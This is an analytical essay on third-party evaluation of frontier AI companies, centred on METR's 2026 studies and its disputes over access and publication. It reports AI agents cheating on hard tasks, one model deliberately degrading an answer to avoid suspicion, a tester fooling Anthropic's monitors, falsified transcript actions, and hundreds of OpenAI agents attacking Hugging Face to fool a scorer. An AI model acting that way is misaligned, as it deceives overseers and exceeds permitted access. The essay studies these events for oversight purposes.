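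Free use matters more as agents take over more of the work. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. If each of the 25 technical staff listed on METR's website used that much for 250 days a year, the bill would be $15 million, or a fifth of the $71 million, every year. An evaluator that can't hire enough people can use agents to read transcripts and write tests, but it gets those agents from the companies it checks, which could cut off its access. So far METR has kept its access while publishing findings that the companies must have disliked.

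Evaluators without METR's reputation have much less to work with. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand and the Centre for AI Security and Access, examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. The researchers asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, data, money and model access it used. They counted a resource as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controlled it for the funded period and the provider couldn't withdraw it at will. A foundation's grant meets that test, but free credits from a company meet it only in part.

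Six of the projects ran or tested models under African leadership:

| Project | What it ran on | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, Uganda | A grant from the Hewlett Foundation | High, though costs limit it |
| SAfriSenti, South Africa | University hardware and ordinary cloud services | High, though it depends on volunteers |
| Lelapa AI, South Africa | Free credits from Microsoft | Partial |
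| Uhura | Commercial APIs, with free credits from OpenAI | Partial |
| AfroBench | Credits from two providers | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Five short-term sources | Partial |

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve cases are also too few for statistical analysis. The more informative result is that no project that controlled only the design reached more than partial independence. AfroBench covered 64 African languages, but its computing credits had an expiry date. None of the benchmarking projects documented computing access beyond the current project, so none could count on testing the next generation of models. None of the twelve projects documented access to a model before its release.

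Money for chips would solve only some of these problems. Sunbird's study of how much data its speech system needed took about 20 hours on high-end chips, and a Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound scans ran on one consumer-grade graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for the ultrasound study, but none of them designed the evaluation or analysed the results. Free computing credits wouldn't have given them the expertise or the say in the work that they lacked.

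Joint tests by government institutes show a similar split. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the published exercises. Canada is a rich country, so poverty can't be the whole explanation, and either country may have chosen its role. The division affects the results, because automated scoring in the 2025 exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring tools.

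Adan and colleagues want developers and cloud companies to offer access for several years at a time, with a right to renew it, and want funders to support lasting institutions instead of single projects. That would help small evaluators, because a benchmark can't measure a new model unless someone can afford to run it again.

### Whether people or money are scarcer

Barnes told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funding but was struggling to hire enough researchers, and that the problem was talent. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", because evaluators lack a viable business model. Barnes is speaking as head of the best-known evaluator in the field, which donors seek out, while Venkatasubramanian is asking how the whole profession could support itself, a problem that a few generous foundations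 don't solve.

The limits on money and talent are also partly connected. In her earlier post, Barnes wrote that fundraising held back METR's recruiting to some degree because of "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. She said METR needs people who might otherwise work for AI developers because it has to judge increasingly complicated arguments about how those developers train their models. With more money, METR raised its offers, and its *Careers* page now describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs".

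Developers also pay staff in shares, which a nonprofit cannot offer, and some investors value Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. Some people still move to nonprofits. The Spanish technology site Xataka names Joe Benton, who came to METR from Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who came from Google DeepMind. In its June progress report, written for donors, METR also reported strong interest from candidates and hires from leading doctoral programmes. Barnes's complaint can still be right if plenty of good people apply but few of them know how a frontier developer works from the inside.

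There is a good case that the budget comparison is irrelevant, because nobody needs to build a model to check one. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two thirds of that went into training, research and internal use. A fairer comparison is with company employees who do similar work. Glass.ai's disputed count found 373 people working full time on safety at four developers. METR's staff is about an eighth of that, far more than the 0.4% in the budget comparison.

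In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR lacks staff. Gyges was responding to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, and the staffing objection is strong for that kind of supervisory work. It is much weaker for a three-week test of a monitoring system, which needs one or two skilled people and a company willing to let them in. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will also work inside Anthropic alongside METR, at Anthropic's expense.

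If METR's 25 technical staff all stopped building tests and doing research, it could assign about six to each of the four developers in its 2026 risk report. Jacob Krell thought six were too few for Anthropic alone. Hiring another 25 at $400,000 each would cost $10 million a year in salaries, which METR could pay for a while out of its new funding commitments. It would also have to find 25 people who understand frontier training and prefer checking developers to working for them.

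## What small outside teams have found inside AI companies

Krell's doubts about six people rest on the critics' fourth premise, that checks give no useful assurance below some level of coverage. METR's work in 2026 is a good test of that premise because METR sent teams of one to three people into companies with thousands of employees and published the results. If the premise is right, these teams should have learned little that was both new and reliable.

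### Four companies in one month

In February 2026 METR began a pilot study of a single risk, "rogue deployment", at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the study.

From 16 February to 16 March, METR examined each company as a whole, because what an agent can get away with depends on the company's safeguards as well as the model. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and told METR how its staff used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public details METR could publish, it wrote one public report, released in May. The companies received a draft a week beforehand but had no right to approve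 it.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents were strong at tasks where they could easily check their progress. They completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, including tasks from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. They were much weaker at tasks that needed strategy or stealth. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given four days, internet access and $5,000 and told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs.

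METR also gave Anthropic's best internal models 32 strategies for evading the company's monitoring, half of them good and half bad, and the models scored close to chance at telling them apart. That is reassuring, but the test was small. A model that could pick the right answer 60% of the time would get about 19 right on average, compared with 16 for guessing, and luck alone often makes a difference of three.

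The evidence on motive was more worrying. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, a model that had obtained the answer key deliberately made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might look suspicious. METR took its cases from company documents, its own tests and incidents that companies reported to it privately. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power. It therefore established only a modest motive, such as taking extra computing power to get a task done.

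Most of what METR learned firsthand about safeguards came from David Rein, who carried out its three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring by playing a misaligned model. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But a model has to do much of its planning in writing, and METR judged that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they could also have read his notes. According to Wiblin, Rein thought a misaligned Claude would often get away with a single action. To achieve much, it would need many actions, and he expected Anthropic to catch it within days, or weeks at most.

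METR concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running once the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

An agent might manage the small operation and fail at the large one partly because each extra step is another chance to be caught. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of going unnoticed. The agent then has a 60% chance of completing ten steps without being caught, but only an 8% chance of completing 50. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 50 rises to 61%. These figures are invented, and real steps are not independent, but they show how a modest gain in skill could remove most of the reassurance that comes from agents failing at large operations. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

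METR knew much more about Anthropic's safeguards than about those at Google, Meta or OpenAI, where no METR tester had yet tried to defeat the monitoring and METR depended on what the companies told it. It also had to accept the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Any of the four could have dropped out without the public knowing. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main question, which may have made the companies look somewhat better. These omissions don't weaken the finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which was unflattering to all four.

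Anthropic took no more than a day to fix one of the weaknesses that Rein found. Rein, a single outsider, spent three weeks there and found faults that a company with thousands of employees had missed or not got round to fixing. That is hard to reconcile with a strict threshold. But he did not show that he had found all the faults, and he suspected that another five to 20 basic ones remained.

### Eleven weeks on one question

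METR had tentatively planned to repeat the four-company study in late 2026. Its next exercise, from August to October, covered only Anthropic and asked a different question: how much was AI speeding up the company's own research? The work took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained its models, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers also met METR often and spent substantial time collecting data and running analyses. METR could therefore draw on far more labour than its own, but it also depended on those two researchers to explain what the data meant. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld relevant information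 in a few cases because it was too sensitive.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models had been gaining 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason, and thought the use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

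In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This could be consistent with progress only doubling, because if just over half of the work behind a new model went 12 times faster and the rest no faster, the whole would go twice as fast. The staff may also have overestimated, as people often do when they judge their own productivity, and METR found their answers hard to interpret.

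Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself wasn't surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying much the same for months. Anthropic had also already published an estimate of about 1.7 for the index, well within METR's interval, so the public number moved only a little. METR added an outsider's judgement, after looking at the company's data, that the number was roughly right and that more computing power did not explain it. That judgement is useful to anyone who discounts what a company says about its own technology just before a stock market listing.

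METR was much less sure about the future. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers can't settle the matter for themselves because of Anthropic's redactions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

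### Three people and 70,000 messages

The Hugging Face investigation was smaller and more hurried. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the six days that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, then a METR contractor, spent at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, whether they collaborated and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

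They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and many had unintentionally been given tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Most of those already active on the shared message board joined in quickly, though they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that one or two agents had earlier been thought responsible.

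It is hard to tell how much of this would have come out without METR. OpenAI presented some of its findings at the Black Hat security conference while the outside team was still working, and published its own report on the same day as METR's. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits the outside assessment with informing the company's own analysis.

OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, for which it gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for studying the attack but poor for learning what the other agents on the message board were doing. The investigators noted gaps like this in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

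To check whether their files were nearly complete, the three investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their files had produced well over 95% of the activity on the main message board during the period they studied, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it, because parts of many were missing. A single incident has a limited set of records, so a small team can obtain nearly all of them, whereas the critics judge coverage across the whole industry.

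The team had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. If the average transcript was two million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), the 1,300 transcripts contained about two billion words, which would take one person more than 70 years of full-time work to read. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free model use, more than ten times what 18 working days cost at the top of METR's advertised pay range. It also raised the limit on how much text the agents could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At two million tokens per transcript, that cut the time for a single pass through all of them from about an hour to under seven minutes.

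The agents were poor investigators. One overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but wasn't confident it would have caught them.

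The records were also not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases the team found were small and obvious tests, and it saw no sign of anything more ambitious, though a successful forgery would be hard to detect.

Small errors of this kind in the team's counts of agents and messages matter little, since 600 attackers would be about as alarming as 700. Errors matter more for the team's explanation of why the agents acted as they did, which depends on how readers, most of them AI agents, interpreted long passages of reasoning. The investigators say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

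The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The team couldn't run the model responsible for about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and said it had barred its own researchers from it too. OpenAI also limited the published findings to 30 verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had over 100.

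METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected what it drafted and redacted. One of the main points in Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* was what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. Cotra, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

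The attack is also relevant to METR's conclusion in May that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment. Hundreds of agents worked together for days on something nobody had authorised, which is closer to a large hidden operation than anything METR had reported in the spring. The attack isn't a direct test of that conclusion, because OpenAI had started the agents itself as part of an approved experiment. But it fits METR's warning that the conclusion would not hold for long.

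### Reviewing Anthropic's case for its own safety

Outsiders can also check a company's argument instead of its systems. Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining why it considers catastrophic harm from its models unlikely, and METR reviews them. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, one that Anthropic published on 11 February and a revision that METR received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision.

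A review of this kind needs few people because there is only one argument to check. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security described the method's weakness to Global Security Mag, distinguishing reviewing someone's homework from seeing how they arrived at the answers. Reviewers can find errors in the reasoning, but they usually have to rely on the company for the facts.

The May 2026 review examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think the evidence supported the claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff's use of AI, which METR said had too few participants, too few possible answers and badly framed questions. METR had also found in earlier research that it was difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". That error matters in a small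 survey, and nobody outside the company could have found it without seeing the answers.

METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It also published a second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which took account of the changes Anthropic was expected to make, but it advised people to read the original. When a company can correct its report after seeing the criticism, people who read only the updated review would get the impression that there had been little to criticise.

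By August the argument had become much longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes three groups of claims about the risk of a misaligned model doing serious harm. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, the model whose safety was in question.

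Three METR employees reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

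Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that a higher risk would have been discovered. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Three people with one document could tell the public that a company's safety argument fell well short of supporting its conclusion, and that the public version made the argument look stronger than it was.

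Two weeks later, METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research, this time with the extensive data from its 11-week assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. In May, METR could rely on the fact that the model at the time couldn't do the research, but by November that was no longer a safe assumption.

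All of METR's reassuring conclusions in 2026 have depended on what models could not yet do. This is a clever way to handle low coverage, because a team that can show that agents are bad at hiding doesn't need to look everywhere for hidden ones. But it also makes the conclusions temporary. As models improve, the critics' premise will become harder to answer, because outsiders will need good evidence about the models' intentions or the companies' safeguards, which takes much more checking.

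### Staff, access and unsettled science

The teams left a lot unanswered, but they could have answered few of these questions just by hiring more people.

| What the teams could not establish | What stood in the way | Would more staff have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Google's and Meta's monitoring would withstand a skilled tester in early 2026 | No METR tester worked inside those companies | Yes, if the companies had let them in |
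| Whether AI agents misread the Hugging Face transcripts | Too much text for people, and unreliable AI readers | Partly |
| How the attacking agents' behaviour arose in training | Outside the agreed questions | No |
| What is speeding up Anthropic's research, in a form the public can check | Redactions | No |
| How far staff estimates of their own productivity can be trusted | No reliable way to measure it | Hardly |
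| Whether a model is misaligned but behaves well when tested | No reliable method | No |

The Hugging Face transcripts are the strongest argument for a bigger team. Ten more people could not have read them all, but they could have checked far more of the agents' work and might have caught the faulty chart sooner. METR also had too few days on site. Its second and third visits greatly improved the findings, and OpenAI could have refused to allow those visits.

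Where the companies limited the questions or the evidence, a team of a hundred would have faced the same limits as a team of three. The larger team still could not have run a model that OpenAI had shut down or published what Anthropic had redacted. These limits depend on agreements, so companies or governments could change them quickly.

More staff would not have solved the problem of evaluation awareness for METR either. With six months to work on the August risk report, METR would probably have found more flaws in the argument, but it still could not have determined whether Anthropic's models behaved well only because they recognised the tests.

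Preparing transcripts for a small outside team can also lead a company to find problems itself. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its staff were putting together transcripts for METR in August when they found some that the search had missed. Those led them to a fourth incident, which dated from January.

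Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further incident of similar or greater severity. No nonprofit could repeat a search of that size, but if Anthropic agreed, a few outsiders could test whether it catches planted break-ins, much as METR has tested the company's monitors.

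## Who grants access, who pays and who decides what is published

Outsiders would need Anthropic's permission to test whether the company's search of its transcripts would catch planted break-ins, and they would need the freedom to publish if the search failed. More staff and money would not give them either. Even a large, skilled team may have too little access to find a problem, or may find one and have no right to tell the public.

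### From the public product to the training records

If a developer announces that it monitors everything its internal agents do, how much outsiders can find out about that claim depends on what the company shares with them.

| What the company provides | What an evaluator can learn about the claim |
|---|---|
| The public product only | Nothing, because the internal agents run elsewhere |
| An unreleased model, through an API | How easily that model gets past a monitor the evaluators build themselves |
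| Internal documents | What the company's monitoring rules require, and whether its argument holds together |
| Interviews with staff | Whether engineers know of exceptions, such as a tool that keeps no logs |
| Logs and training records | What share of the agents' runs the monitor actually read |

METR has worked at several of these levels. It had an API connection for GPT-5.6 Sol, and transcripts and conversations with staff for the Hugging Face investigation. The company may also have chosen which records to provide, so it matters how much an auditor can check independently.

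Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, an auditor can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

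In the example, an AAL-1 auditor might report that the monitor worked on the runs the company supplied. An AAL-2 auditor would also compare what engineers said with the company's records. An auditor would need to reach AAL-4, which would require new technical methods, to rule out that the company had a second set of machines running agents nobody watched.

AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. An evaluation could meet conditions of this kind and still give only the lowest level of assurance, because an evaluator can be independent and transparent but run only a narrow test.

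Companies are more likely to open their records if evaluators can keep them secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from fields where such secrecy is routine, such as letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose having AI systems analyse material that is too sensitive to share at all. That could be risky, given the trouble the Hugging Face investigators had with AI readers, because auditors who can't see the material can't easily catch the AI's mistakes.

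### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's scheme of October 2026 is the most detailed attempt so far to tie access to the right to publish. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore chose to show the material to outsiders and let them report their conclusions. Reuters described three tiers of access.

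| Tier | Who is in it | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | A narrow task, currently the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | Nobody named so far | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
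| Highest | Six METR employees | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

The six have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

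Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (how their internal parts are arranged) remain off limits. Without customer data, METR cannot follow Maurice Chiodo's recommendation to sample the public's conversations with Claude. It can still study Anthropic's internal agents, which matter more for METR's main question of whether developers are losing control of their models.

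The ban on architectural details could prove the more serious limit. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share these details, after an internal check, when there is good reason to. There will sometimes be good reason, because much of today's monitoring depends on models reasoning in words. If a developer built a model that did more of its reasoning in internal signals that people can't read, an evaluator who knew only how the model behaved might be slow to discover why its written reasoning had become less informative.

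Anthropic also requires the team to keep the rest of METR out of its work, including METR researchers who have other projects with the company. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the team can't ask its METR colleagues to check an analysis or help read many documents. If every developer insisted on the same rule, METR would need a separate team for each, with its own specialists.

### The dispute over publication

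METR's right to publish without a veto resulted from a negotiation. In his September essay, Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of these people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. A week later Anthropic announced the three tiers.

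Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, because evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

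These answers do not refute much of the original report. Anthropic confirmed that it wants to approve new evaluators' reports, which is editorial control, though perhaps only temporary. OpenAI denied wanting control over the whole text, but a company that is allowed to remove anything confidential has a lot of control over how much evidence readers see. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. The companies do have real reasons to worry, because evaluators who work inside one developer could take its methods to a rival, and both companies were heading for very large stock market listings.

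One of Reuters' sources said the talks had covered two ways to prevent leaks. A company could bar embedded evaluators from working at another developer at the same time, or have its own employees watch them work. The first would make evaluators even scarcer. The second would show the company what worried the evaluators, and its staff might speak less freely in front of a colleague. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

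The same two organisations can agree to different terms for different assessments. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that when METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Anthropic was able to review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Readers who have heard that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings still need to know which agreement covered a given report.

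Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, which shows how much a company can remove even without a veto. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described this work as separate from that of the embedded evaluators, but the redaction rights were similar. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions also limited METR's ability to share more detailed estimates of the speed-up.

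The right to criticise a redaction is worth less if the critic can't say what was redacted. Lilian Edwards, emerita professor of law, innovation and society at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions "are going to be a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei had promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Anthropic kept that promise in November, when METR published the unwelcome conclusion that the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. But readers had to take METR's word for much of the reasoning about the speed of research.

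Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, sees this as a large loss. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there is little point yet in asking outsiders to verify companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra thinks outsiders should instead investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Competing companies could then copy whatever works, scientists elsewhere could join the discussion about standards, and everyone could see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

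Cotra thinks the Hugging Face report came close enough to this ideal that a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can. Few readers of the November report could claim that. Part of the difference is the subject, because details of how 1,200 agents got out of control embarrass OpenAI but would not help a rival much, while the causes of faster research would be valuable to one. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and a shorter version to the public. That would let somebody besides the evaluator check the reasoning, though the public would still have to trust whoever read the full report.

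Readers also can't learn from redaction notices what evaluators decide not to write. METR and Redwood Research told readers of the Hugging Face report that they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by the findings. But a change of emphasis can move a fact from the first paragraph to the fortieth. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access and "know that it comes at a cost".

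### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees willing to explain what the records mean. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who published their objections on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

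Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean leaking intellectual property. He denied leaking any and called the reason a pretext.

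OpenAI disputed this account. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", that it had not punished anyone for raising safety concerns, and that it remained committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that the company referred to a further breach of trust that the researchers' statements had left out, but did not say what it was or whether it had told the researchers. His impression was that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers.

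Nobody has published evidence that settles the matter. The two accounts could both be partly true, because an employee can break a rule on confidential information and still lose his job mainly for being a nuisance. OpenAI may have had legal reasons for saying little, but whichever account is right, its silence could discourage contact with METR. An employee who learns that a colleague lost his job over contacts with METR, but not which contacts, has good reason to avoid METR altogether. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers warned that this was already happening among their former colleagues. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models and support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with those recommendations.

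Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. If it did, METR would lose access to the company even though OpenAI had not publicly objected to anything METR had done.

Anthropic's arrangement reduces some of this risk, since its employees know which categories they may not share and can discuss the rest. But clear rules help only if they also protect employees after they share information. An evaluator can't provide that protection because it has no say in whom the company fires. This is presumably why evaluators asked for protection from retaliation as well as broad access in their open letter of September 2026.

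### What independence consists of

More than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed that letter when it came out, and more than 200 have now signed. They wanted embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP reported that, at a minimum, this meant frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and the evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. Anthropic similarly says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

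An evaluator's independence depends on who owns it, who pays it and what other business it does with the company it evaluates. It also depends on whether its staff have personal ties to the company and whether the company can shut it out. Accenture and METR, which both evaluate Anthropic, differ on most of these points.

| Part of independence | Accenture, through Faculty | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A separate company | A nonprofit with no shareholders |
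| Payment | Anthropic pays for the work directly | Donors pay; Anthropic gives free model use |
| Other business | A joint business group with Anthropic, announced in December 2025 | No commercial business, though companies have adopted safety policies based on an approach METR helped to develop |
| Personal ties | Not a prominent criticism so far | Critics point to ties with Anthropic's investors and staff |
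| Power to withdraw access | Anthropic controls both the access and the money | Anthropic controls the access but not the money |

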